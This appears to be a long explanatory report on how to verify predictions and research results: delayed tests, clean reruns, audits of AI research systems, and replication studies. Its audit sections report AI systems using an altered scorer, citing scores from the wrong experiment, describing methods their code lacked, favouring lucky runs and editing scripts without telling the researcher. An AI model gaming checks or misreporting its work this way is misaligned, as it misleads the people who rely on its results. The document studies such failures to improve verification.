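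The best program went from well ahead of the experts to slightly behind them. Lee and colleagues say the early lead was misleading because teams could adjust their programs to the leaderboard and because, on the targets from CASP, they worked nearly a year after Vfold and could use newly published structures. The delayed test removed both advantages. With only ten puzzles, the final differences are not statistically significant, so the experts did not clearly win. The order among the programs changed less, and the same three teams led on all 20 later targets.

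### Forecasts of world events

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of events a week to ten years ahead. Some questions concern data series such as interest rates and share prices. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, where a crowd's estimate is already available. It compares the systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy.

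A system appears on a preliminary leaderboard after about ten days, once 225 of its data questions have resolved, and on the main one after 50 days. The two leaderboards can give different impressions. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but by mid-April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. The reversal is a matter of record, though Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

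By July the AI systems had moved up again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists 17 entries above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. On the main board, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. A model just ahead of the superforecasters after ten days can easily fall behind them later. The institute considers its early rankings stable, which may be true where the gaps are large.

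A worker can copy someone else's forecast even when the answers do not exist yet. Good Judgment cites the ForecastBench team's finding that GPT-4.5, when its prompt included market forecasts, gave exactly the market's figure on 26 of 122 questions. The scoring helped copiers in the early weeks because, as the ForecastBench (2025) team explained, the benchmark scored forecasts on market questions against the crowd's estimate until the event settled the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore used the market price as the baseline. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

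Professionals and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. In the latest results (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

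### Hurricanes

Weather services routinely score forecasts this way. Each forecast has a timestamp, the storm's outcome is known within days, and a rival forecast for the same storm serves as the baseline.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares Google DeepMind's hurricane model with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, calculated the average errors through 6 September across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model's errors in predicting a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30% smaller than the center's. It roughly matched the center on wind strength, where a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did best. The model had also beaten the official path forecasts at most lead times in 2025, so luck is a less likely explanation.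 *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that it was still ahead in mid-October.

Average error can miss qualities that users need, such as consistency from one forecast to the next. DeepMind's model had the smallest path error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, but its forecasts shifted from run to run. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Franklin judges that the official forecast settled on the right path sooner. People deciding whether to evacuate need a steady forecast, so a score that ignores steadiness is incomplete even when it is calculated after the outcome is known.

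Lowry also describes a correction to a European AI model that had badly underestimated storm strength. The correction cut the error on the 2025 storms by a factor of three, but this was a back test, because the developers already knew how those storms had turned out. Only new storms can show whether the improvement lasts. After the RNA contest, Lee and colleagues built a program that outscored every entry on the 20 final targets. The outcomes were already known in that case too, and they say the program still needs a new blind test.

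### How many outcomes to wait for

Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and another 75%, and the organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each system is scored on its own independent sample, the number of outcomes needed per system is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If 20 outcomes arrive each week for each system, the organiser will wait just over a year.

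As with hidden test data, comparing the two systems usually takes fewer cases if both are scored on the same ones. If only the better system is right in 10% of cases and only the weaker one in 5%, about 470 shared outcomes are enough to tell them apart, and collecting those takes under six months. If the systems' errors are unrelated, using the same cases reduces the number needed by almost nothing.

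The calculation assumes the outcomes are independent. Forecasts issued six hours apart for the same hurricane tend to be wrong in the same direction, so hundreds of forecasts from ten storms contain much less information than the same number of forecasts from separate storms would.

### What the wait costs

Scoring on later outcomes delays feedback. A CASP team finds out once every two years which of its ideas worked, and a company may need to make a decision before the outcomes arrive. Organisers can sometimes produce the future data themselves. For *Ribonanza*, an earlier RNA contest on Kaggle, a laboratory made and measured most of the final test molecules after the contest had begun. It deliberately made them longer than the training molecules, so the test conditions differed from those in training.

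Holding back the whole payment until scoring makes the worker go unpaid in the meantime and bear the risk of events nobody could foresee. Paying part on delivery and the rest after scoring reduces that burden and still gives the worker a reason to do work that lasts.

Frozen programs can stop working for reasons unrelated to their predictions. The contest platform AIcrowd had to rerun more than 1,000 submissions on a new dataset, and some failed. Its *UPDATE / EXTENSION* describes how staff sent feedback or applied automatic patches. A patch changes frozen work, so the rules should list which repairs are allowed. Updating a file path is harmless, but retraining the model would give the worker a second attempt.

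### What a delayed test can miss

A fragile result can pass because the scoring period happened to suit it. The 2026 hurricane season took place during one of the strongest El Niño events on record, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather worldwide. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that the Atlantic had ten named storms but only one hurricane, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes. DeepMind's results that year are therefore weaker evidence of how it would perform in a busy Atlantic season. In the RNA contest, 19 of the 20 final targets (95%) resembled a known structure, compared with 56% in the 2024 CASP round. That favoured programs that search for similar structures, and Lee and colleagues warn that the advantage may not carry over to unfamiliar RNA.

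A worker can also raise an average by predicting only the easy cases. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, two bots had averages that would have placed them in the top five, but one had answered only 51 of the 297 questions and the other 137. Metaculus ranks by total score, which put them 41st and 21st. ForecastBench instead adjusts scores for question difficulty, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. An organiser who needs an answer for every case can require one.

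Some failures appear only after the waiting period ends. A lender can tell little from three months of repayments about which loans will fail in their second year. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but Good Judgment points out that the few resolved by April 2026 were mostly short-range. A longer wait catches more slow failures but worsens every drawback described above.

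### When the world changes

Sound work can fail a delayed test because the world changed. For example, a model may predict cancellations well until the company doubles its prices. Comparison with a baseline frozen on the same day helps to show whether the work was fragile or the world changed.

Suppose the model was correct for 80% of customers at delivery, and a simple rule based on recent logins was correct for 74%. After the price rise, the model drops to 71%. If the rule has dropped to 65%, both have lost nine points, and prediction has probably become harder. If the rule is still at 74%, the model probably relied on something that didn't last. As in the first case, both baselines' scores in the RNA contest fell along with the teams' when the organisers replaced some of the leaderboard targets after seven weeks, which showed that the new targets were harder.

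The baseline must be scored on the same outcomes as the forecasts it is compared with. ForecastBench's superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions from those given to newer AI systems, so comparing the two depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this its main objection to the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

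Even a fresh baseline can mislead if the change affects it and the model differently. For example, a new billing system may scramble the model's payment data without affecting a rule that uses only logins. Using several baselines that rely on different information makes this easier to spot.

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If the company offers a discount to everyone the model flags as likely to leave, some who would have left will stay, and the score will count those correct warnings as mistakes. The company can test the model fairly by withholding the offer from a random group of flagged customers, but it will lose some whom a discount would have kept.

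## Running the delivered work again in a clean environment

Hidden and delayed tests need predictions, and many results contain none, such as an economist's estimate of the effect of a tax or an engineer's report that a new program schedules the same jobs in less time. An inspector can still rerun the delivered code and check whether it produces the reported number. This usually takes hours or days, without holding back data or waiting for an outcome.

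### How to do it

The inspector gives the code everything the worker delivered and nothing else.

1. Start with an empty machine, usually a container that holds only an operating system and the programming language.
2. Install the outside software packages on the worker's list, in the exact versions listed.
3. Copy in the delivered code and the raw data, but none of the worker's result files.
4. Run the whole analysis from one command, with no manual steps.
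5. Score the output with the inspector's own copy of the scoring program.
6. Repeat the run with several random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers) and compare the scores with the reported one, using a tolerance fixed beforehand.

Many deliveries fail when they are run again in a clean environment. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) had three coding agents write 300 projects and ran each one with only the packages its agent had listed. Of these projects, 68.3% worked. The rate was 89.2% for Python and 44.0% for Java.

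A package list that works today can also fail next year. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of a Python project that lists only pandas, a package for handling tables. The installer adds the five other packages that pandas needs. Unless the list fixes the versions of all six, the project may produce different numbers, or none, after a later installation.

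In 1,000 agent-written projects, Vangala and Malik compared the packages the agent listed, those the installer added and those the program loaded when it ran. For the same task, agreement between the agents' lists was as low as 7%, and an agent rarely produced the same list twice. Recording what a program loads gives a more accurate list, but only for that run, so it misses any package needed only for an unusual kind of input that the run didn't include.

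The re-run should start from the raw data because intermediate files can be out of date. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes an analysis in which an agent edits the script for step 2 without telling the researcher. Step 8 depends on a file from step 2, so its result no longer matches the code. Running all the steps would expose the mismatch, but running step 8 alone would reproduce the outdated result exactly.

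The inspector also has to decide which repairs to allow, as with frozen forecasting programs. Recording the outcome both before and after repairs helps distinguish a program that needs one missing line from one that nobody can run.

### How close is close enough

Programs that use random numbers rarely give exactly the same score twice, so the inspector must allow some tolerance when comparing scores. The inspector will reject sound work if the tolerance is too tight and miss errors if it is too loose. An inspector who chooses the tolerance after seeing the scores can justify either accepting or rejecting the work.

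In their audit of AI research systems, Meng and colleagues made the tolerance depend on how noisy the score was. They scored each program five times and allowed a relative difference of

max( 1%, 3*s*/|*m*| )

where *m* is the mean of the five scores and *s* is their standard deviation.

Suppose five re-runs score 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102. The mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 1.58, so the tolerance is 3 × 1.58 / 100, or 4.7%. A reported score of 104 passes and 106 fails. If all five re-runs had scored exactly 100, the 1% minimum would apply and a reported 102 would fail.

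This rule rejects honest work more often than it seems to. Normally distributed noise falls more than three standard deviations from the mean only 0.3% of the time, but five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. So a single honest run reported by the worker would fall outside the limit about one time in 20. With 20 re-runs, that would happen less than one time in 100.

The rule also lets lucky runs pass. If a worker tries ten seeds and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. In the example that is 102.4, well within the limit. Asking for the mean over a stated number of seeds, instead of a single score, makes this selection harder.

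### An audit of five AI research systems

The May 2026 audit by Meng and colleagues covered five systems that carry out experiments and write papers about them. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computing problems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud regions or ordering database transactions. One problem's score depends on running time, so the auditors re-scored only the 12 papers per system on the other four problems. They took the main score from each paper and compared it with the score the benchmark's official scorer gave the delivered program.

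| System | Papers whose score matched |
|---|---|
| Sakana AI-Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 |

Overall, 42 of the 60 scores matched. The mismatches had several causes, and some of them do not count against the work.

| Cause | What happened | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Missing helper files | AutoResearchClaw programs called files missing from the delivery | Cosmetic success, with a caveat |
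| Patched scoring program | AutoResearchClaw used an altered copy of the official scorer | Cosmetic success |
| Score from another experiment | Four Sakana papers gave the score of a program other than the one delivered | Cosmetic success |
| Settings that depended on the environment | Two Sakana programs skipped their tuning step during the audit | Closer to a false failure |
| Unseeded noise | Scores on the transaction problem varied by 2–3% between runs | False failure, if the reported run was typical |

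AutoResearchClaw plans its work as several files, but the benchmark accepts only one. The missing helper files existed in the system's own experiment folder. The check was right to fail the single file, because someone who received only that file could not have used it, but a customer who received the whole folder might have had no trouble.

The patched scorer only looks like a success, even if the patch fixed a real bug, because nobody can compare its scores with those from the official scorer.

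In the Sakana papers, the model that wrote the text had summaries of every experiment and took scores from the wrong ones. This inflated one cloud-transfer result by 56% and one transaction result by 17%. In another paper, the score from the wrong experiment was 4.7% too low, so these mix-ups did not always improve the reported results.

The environment-dependent programs are harder to judge. One scored 26.26 when it tuned itself and 22.34 when it did not. It skipped tuning whenever a certain environment variable was set, and that variable was set during re-scoring. The auditors had added a guarded scoring routine to the system's starting code, and the variable, judging by its name, seems to have belonged to that routine. Outside the audit, the program would probably have reached the reported score. However, it tuned itself by repeatedly calling the official scorer, which broke the task's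 rules, and a separate check flagged this.

Noise doesn't explain every small mismatch either. Meng and colleagues list 22 confirmed errors, including those in papers on the running-time problem. In nine of them, the paper's score was within 5% of the re-run's, and was better all nine times. If the differences were independent noise, equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be one in 512, so the systems probably reported their luckier runs.

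A re-run can come close to a paper's reported score even when the program doesn't implement the method the paper describes. An AutoResearchClaw paper on the transaction problem describes a method built on compact integer codes and a fast approximate cost model, but the program contains neither. The paper reported a score of 3,311, and the re-runs averaged 3,214. The 3% difference was just outside the tolerance, so judged by the scores alone, the result looks like a false failure. A slightly looser tolerance would have passed it.

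Re-scoring was most useful where a paper was internally consistent but wrong. DeepScientist's only failure was a paper that relabelled a cost as a benefit, so the highest-cost result looked like the best. An AutoResearchClaw paper replaced a measure that runs from 0 to 1 with one of its own and reported a score of about 1.5 million. It compared that score with a baseline on the same invented scale, so the comparison would have looked normal to a reader.

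Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system with the perfect record. Part of its advantage is legitimate, because it checks each number in a draft against the experiment log before finishing the paper, and any developer could add such a step. But Meng and colleagues also had to adapt the rival systems to the benchmark, changing 16 files in Sakana's system and 19 in AI-Researcher. After Sakana's papers were complete, they changed how the system picks its final program, and in all 15 runs the newly chosen program used a different algorithm from the one in the paper. They still consider the score check valid, but they warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking, and ScientistOne's result differs from DeepScientist's by only one paper.

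A matching score also doesn't show how the program got it. One of ScientistOne's own programs used the column-shuffling trick mentioned earlier, and its score still reproduced.

### Re-running published social science

SCORE, the American programme introduced earlier, gives the best estimate of how often published results by human researchers survive this kind of check. Miske and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. Data were available for 144 of them, and the team could rebuild the dataset for another 38 from original sources such as census records. Analysts tested 143 of these 182 papers and reproduced 53.6% exactly and 73.5% at least approximately. A paper with several claims could count in part, so two successes out of three counted as two-thirds of a paper.

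"Approximately" meant within 15% of the original effect or within 0.05 of the original p-value. For the reading app with a reported gain of 4 points, any result from 3.4 to 4.6 would count. The p-value rule is loose enough that a re-run giving 0.07 would agree with an original of 0.03, although only the original meets the usual threshold for significance.

Only some of these tests re-ran the original code, because analysts often had no code and had to write their own. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that analysts reproduced 77% of papers exactly, and 91% at least approximately, when they had the authors' data and code. When they had to rebuild the dataset, they reproduced about 11% exactly.

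The difference is large, but sharing may not have caused all of it. Researchers who publish their code may already be more careful, and some journals that require sharing also check the results before publication. Some failures were also probably false. WesternU lists analysts' own mistakes, unclear descriptions and differences between computers among the possible causes.

Only about one in eight of the original 600 papers produced an exact match, mainly because missing material kept the analysts from testing most of the others. Access to data may be improving, since the share of sampled journals that require data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025.

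### Making the re-run part of the task

Whoever sets a task can require from the start that the delivered work be runnable. In OpenAI's benchmark *PaperBench* (2025), an AI agent receives a machine-learning paper and must rebuild its experiments without looking at the original code. The agent submits its code with a script called reproduce.sh, which must run everything needed to regenerate the results. The replication succeeds if the script produces the results in the paper.

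According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new research agent benchmark Paperbench*, the evaluators test the finished folder in a clean environment. The script must therefore reinstall any software it needs that the agent installed while working, and a number that appeared once on the agent's screen gets no credit. The agent can't see the detailed grading criteria, so it can't write a script that satisfies only those.

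Rerunning a script in a clean environment does not reveal whether an agent copied the answers. The paper contains the numbers the script should produce, and a script that only prints them will give the same output on any machine. To catch this, a grader can read the code, or change the seed or part of the data and see whether the output changes.

Delivered tests need a similar check, because they may pass on a clean machine even if they can't detect errors. Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and confirming that at least one test then fails.

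### When every number reproduces and the conclusion is wrong

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five studies that an AI agent planned, carried out and wrote up without research advice from people. Each delivery included a single command that regenerated the numbers, tables and figures without calling AI models, whose answers might have changed since the original run. A second AI model, from a different developer, re-ran every first draft and reproduced the reported numbers. In one case the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original.

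That paper also had the most serious fault of the five. The agent was testing whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to identify wetlands with similar water patterns, beyond what maps of terrain and surface water already show. It had planned control tests with scrambled summaries and had written a rule to qualify its claim if these did as well as the real ones. The scrambled summaries changed the result about as much as the real ones, but the draft's abstract still reported an improvement without the qualification. After the review, the agent rewrote the main result to say that it had not established an improvement.

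The other drafts had similar problems. One led its abstract with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results. Another took both the correct answers and the labels for checking them from the same database. Altogether, the reviewer raised 40 points and asked for major revisions to four of the five papers. The agent accepted 29 points in full and 11 in part.

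The evidence is limited because the reviewer was an AI model and no human expert had judged the papers. But several of the faults, such as the planned tests missing from the draft, are visible in the records without much expertise. Running the work again could not have revealed them, because it repeats the agent's choices.

The same is true when a system checks its own work. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run the whole research cycle on their own, and seven of them check their work only through mechanical re-runs. Only one, which is older than today's language-model agents, included outside validation in the cycle.

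### Costs and cheaper substitutes

How much a re-run adds to the computing cost depends on how the worker reached the result. Suppose a team trains 200 models at $240 each and delivers the best. The search costs $48,000, and training the best model five more times costs $1,200, or 2.5% of that. If the result instead comes from one large training run, a single re-run doubles the computing cost.

Labour is often the larger expense. SCORE's reproducibility study involved 128 researchers. Barnes estimates that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, and that a person may then need days or weeks to confirm the code is correct. The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test* reports that experts typically need dozens of hours to evaluate one paper for PaperBench, so OpenAI built an AI grader.

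AI reviewers can need much less time when the worker has prepared the delivery for them. In Fujimura's project, the five reviews took 20 to 73 minutes each, about 7% of the time the agent had spent on the research. The studies were small enough for a laptop, and the reviewer did not have to work out how to run them because a single command did it.

When a full re-run costs too much, the inspector can repeat part of the work. Fujimura's reviewer refitted the main model and six control models in the wetland study and obtained exactly the same predictions. The inspector should choose which part to repeat after the worker has delivered, and should include the headline number. Restarting from intermediate files saves the most money but would miss an outdated file like the one in Barnes's example.

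*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a cheaper version of PaperBench that doesn't run the code, because the full evaluation is slow and expensive. This version grades only whether the code appears to correctly implement the paper being replicated. Reading the code may reveal a wrong algorithm, but it cannot show that the program finishes or that it produced the reported numbers.

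Random audits work better for judging a worker or a system than for judging one result. If 20 of 100 deliveries are fragile and the inspector re-runs ten at random, the chance of finding at least one fragile delivery is about 90%. If only five are fragile, it falls to about 42%. Either way, most fragile results go undetected. Penalties do little to prevent honest mistakes, but the prospect of an audit can discourage deliberate cheating if the penalty is large enough. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, a worker who gains $1,000 from a false result must stand to lose more than $9,000 for cheating to be unprofitable.

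Inspecting logs takes less effort than any other substitute for a rerun, and it can find some errors without new computation. The auditors traced one inflated Sakana score to a line in the summary of a side experiment. ScientistOne automatically attaches a log line to each number in its papers, and a program then checks the number against the log. The program confirmed 627 of 639 numbers, and most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". File modification times also help, because a result file older than the script that is supposed to produce it is probably out of date.

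A log is only as trustworthy as whoever writes it, as the shared errors in Dong's experiment showed. Barnes proposes a log that records every change anyone makes to any file. If the computing platform keeps that log where the worker can't edit it, a forged number is much harder to hide.

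## Replicating the finding with new code or new data

Because a re-run repeats the worker's choices, finding out whether the result depends on them takes new code, a different analysis or new data.

| Check | What it can expose | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Re-implementation | Coding errors, undocumented steps, gains that came from data the second worker doesn't have | The dataset, and any mistake in the description of the method |
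| Analytic robustness | A result that is true under only one analysis | Wrong data, and accidents of the sample |
| Replication | Accidents of the sample, and faults in the original dataset | The analysis plan, the measuring instrument and anything else the two studies share |

Re-implementing an analysis in new code can't reveal that a finding came from a lucky sample, because the new code runs on the same data. Replication with new data can, but the replicator usually follows the original analysis plan and repeats any mistake in it. The Center for Open Science reports that measures of repeatability and credibility were only weakly related in the SCORE programme.

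### Rebuilding a model from a short description

Re-implementing a method can reveal that the first worker exploited the test data, if the second worker gets less data than the first. Bertran and colleagues built such a test with Claude Opus agents in three roles. An explorer tries up to several hundred versions of a model and sees each one's score on a validation set. A compressor reads the explorer's logs and best program, then describes the method in a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). A reproducer with no memory of the earlier work receives only that description and the training data, and writes its own program. It never sees the validation data or scores, and it is told not to search for better settings. The experimenters then score its model on the validation data.

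One way to check a method's gains is to have a compressor write a short description of the method and a reproducer rebuild it from that description. A good method can be described this briefly. One 64-token example names a small pretrained language model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. Gains fitted to the validation set should vanish, because they depend on details of particular examples that the description has no space for. The compressor could advise training on the validation data, but the reproducer couldn't follow that advice because it doesn't have the data.

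Withholding the data matters as much as keeping the description short, because even a short description can contain the labels. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 128-token description can carry about 2,100 bits, and the labels of 200 images in ten classes take up only about 660 bits. Those labels are useless to an agent that doesn't have the images.

The counting argument behind one-bit feedback also gives a margin of error for the rebuilt model. With at most *B* tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, *n* validation cases and a risk of error δ, the margin is

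ε = √( ((*B* + 1) ln *V* + ln(2/δ)) / (2*n*) )

For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, 5,000 cases and a 5% risk, the formula gives a margin of about 20 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. The formula counts every possible string of tokens, although a compressor would write only a tiny fraction of them. The margin also applies only to the rebuilt model, not the explorer's. The case for the method therefore depends on the results Bertran and colleagues got when they tried it.

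| Length of description | What they rebuilt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 41 successive best models from eight datasets | 38 came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it |
| 32 tokens | The same 41 | 38 again |
| 16 tokens | One language model, five times | No loss on held-back data |
| 8 tokens | The same language model, five times | A sharp drop, once the batch size and two other settings no longer fitted |
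| None | Models for six datasets, three times each | About as good as the explorer's first attempt |

The 5% tolerance is generous on tasks with little room for improvement. On a task that classifies the sentiment of sentences, reproducers with no description averaged 91.1% accuracy, while the best model under one-bit feedback reached 94.3%. That is only 3.5% higher, so a reproduction made without a description would probably have passed. The result is more informative on an artificial gene-expression dataset, where the corresponding figures were 62% and 75%.

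The detection test used the explorers described earlier, which were given the validation examples and told to maximise the score by any means. To make overfitting even easier, Bertran and colleagues shrank some validation sets, in one case to 200 images, and added wrong labels to two datasets. A model counted as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its score on held-back data. The check flagged a model if its validation score was more than 5% better than a rebuild's from 128 tokens. It flagged all 38 overfitted models and 6 of the other 64, which gives the 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity mentioned earlier.

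Some of those 64 models were not clean. Their explorers also had the validation data, and a model with an 8% gap counted as honest, so some of the six false alarms may have been correct. The conditions also favoured blatant exploitation, so the perfect sensitivity may not hold for subtler cases.

If 5% of 1,000 results are exploitative, the check catches all 50 and also flags 9% of the other 950, or about 86. So only 50 of the 136 flagged results, about 37%, are exploitative. Because the false-alarm rate comes from only 64 models, that share could plausibly be from about 22% to 54%.

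A flag is therefore a reason to check the result again. If bad luck in rebuilding caused all the false alarms, requiring two failed rebuilds would reduce them to about eight, and 87% of the flagged results would be exploitative. But a second rebuild won't help if the description left out something essential, which is how Bertran and colleagues explain the failures in the ordinary runs. In that case, the inspector should ask for a longer description.

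Some fragile results replicate no matter how many times someone rebuilds them. For example, a fresh agent would perfectly rebuild the subscription model that relied on the date of the last retention call, because the model is easy to describe and the misleading column is in the training data.

### Analysing the same data another way

A second analyst who gets the research question instead of a description of the method may make different choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested how much those choices matter. They took one claim from each of 100 studies in SCORE's sample and gave it, with the original data, to at least five analysts. The 457 analysts ran 504 re-analyses. Each analyst could read the original paper, chose the analysis that seemed best and reported one main result.

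The researchers compared results using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. Of the 396 re-analyses they could compare this way, 34% came within 0.05 of the original and 57% within 0.20. Conclusions matched more often than effect sizes did. Of all the re-analyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

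All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half of them did in 80. The rate of unanimous support depends heavily on the number of analysts. If every re-analysis had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original claim, all five would agree in only 22% of studies. The higher observed rate of 34% suggests that disagreement was concentrated in certain studies, but it would still fall if each study had ten analysts instead of five. Anyone using this check as a test has to specify both the number of analysts and the required level of agreement, since requiring unanimity would have failed 66 of these claims and requiring a majority would have failed 20.

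Incompetence doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since analysts who rated their own expertise higher were no closer to the original results. Studies with larger samples were no more robust than smaller ones. Nearly half of the experimental conclusions held up in every re-analysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones, perhaps because experiments leave analysts fewer choices.

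The re-analyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a median *d* of 0.35 against 0.43 in the original papers. The original researchers may have favoured analyses that gave larger effects, or the re-analysts may have been keen to find something different. Reading the original paper could also have moved the re-analysts towards its result. The sample favoured the original papers, since Aczel and colleagues excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose results SCORE had tried and failed to reproduce.

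A version of this method called a *multiverse analysis* needs only one analyst, who runs every reasonable combination of choices. In the reading-app study, the analyst might adjust for age or not, treat absent pupils in three ways and score the test in two ways, which makes 12 analyses. If the gain appears in 11 of them, the result doesn't depend much on those choices. If it appears in only three, the analyst should report which three. This method suits data that outsiders can't see, but the analyst still decides which combinations are reasonable and could pad the list with favourable ones.

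### Testing published claims on new data

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replication study, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers. All the papers had reported a positive result between 2009 and 2018. Some replicators collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not used.

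Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. Counting each paper once lowers the rate to 49.3%. Another 24 claims (8.8%) gave a significant result with an opposing pattern.

The effects also shrank, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Some decline was to be expected because SCORE selected only positive results. A study that overestimates an effect by chance is more likely to reach significance, and a second study will usually find a smaller effect.

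Some of the failed replications may have missed effects that are real but small. The median replication had 99.6% statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) for an effect as large as the original. But if the original estimate was inflated, the real effect is smaller and harder to detect. A replication with the median sample size of 545 cases has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

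The sample was not fully random either. SCORE drew 1,500 eligible papers at random, but which of them were replicated depended on teams' expertise and resources. Teams started replications of 198 papers and finished 164. It is unknown whether more expensive studies would have replicated better or worse.

### Three ways to judge the same replication

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to the replications, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the criterion. Part of this range arises because not every criterion could be used for every paper, and the rest comes from differences between the criteria.

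Suppose the original reading-app study, with 800 pupils, found a gain of 4 points with a standard error of 1.5. One replication has 3,600 pupils and finds a gain of 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.7. Another has only 440 pupils and finds a gain of 3 points, with a standard error of 2.

| Criterion | Success rate in SCORE | 3,600 pupils: 1.5 points (95% interval 0.1 to 2.9) | 440 pupils: 3 points (95% interval −0.9 to 6.9) |
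|---|---|---|---|
| The replication is significant, with the same pattern | 49.3% | Success | Failure |
| The original effect lies inside the replication's interval | 28.6% | Failure | Success |
| The two studies combined are significant | 74.8% | Success (1.9 points, standard error 0.6) | Success (3.6 points, standard error 1.2) |

The first criterion is whether there is an effect of any size, so the large replication succeeds even though its estimate is less than half the original.

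Under the second rule, a replication succeeds if the new data are compatible with a gain of 4 points. Imprecise studies pass this test more easily than precise ones, so a replicator who wants to confirm a result can recruit fewer pupils. The rule also treats the original estimate as exact, and it would fail a replication that found a much larger gain.

The third criterion combines the original study with the replication, so the original result helps determine whether the replication counts as a success. An analyst weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error. If the small replication had found a gain of exactly zero, the combined estimate would still be significant, at 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.2. Tyner and colleagues suggest that such criteria may be useful only when it is safe to assume that nobody selected the original for its positive result.

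### The A-Lab's new materials

A dispute over a robotic laboratory shows how much a result can depend on the definition of success. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes and heats powders and analyses the products without human help. Its developers announced their results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). They originally reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World (2024).

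The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software looks for the mixture of compounds that best fits the pattern. Several mixtures may fit about equally well.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, copied the published patterns from the graphs and fitted them again with the same software. They concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. Among the 36 compounds that the original paper counted as full successes, they found at least one of these problems in 35:

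- In 18 cases, the fit was too poor to identify the product.
- In 8, the structure used for the fit was not the one that the developers had predicted.
- In 24, the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered one, and nothing in the data showed the order.
- In 3, the identification was correct but the compound was already known.

The central issue was whether the crystals were ordered. In an ordered crystal, two metals occupy separate, regular positions, whereas in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was supposed to have magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce extra peaks. Those peaks were missing, and the rest of the pattern matched a long-studied disordered mixture. A compound of lead, tin and antimony was harder to judge because its ordered and disordered forms have almost identical patterns. Leeman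 and colleagues could explain that sample with two known compounds, one of them related to the pigment Naples yellow.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 to an early version of the criticism. Chemistry World reports that he presented more data to show that the laboratory had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better analysis, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

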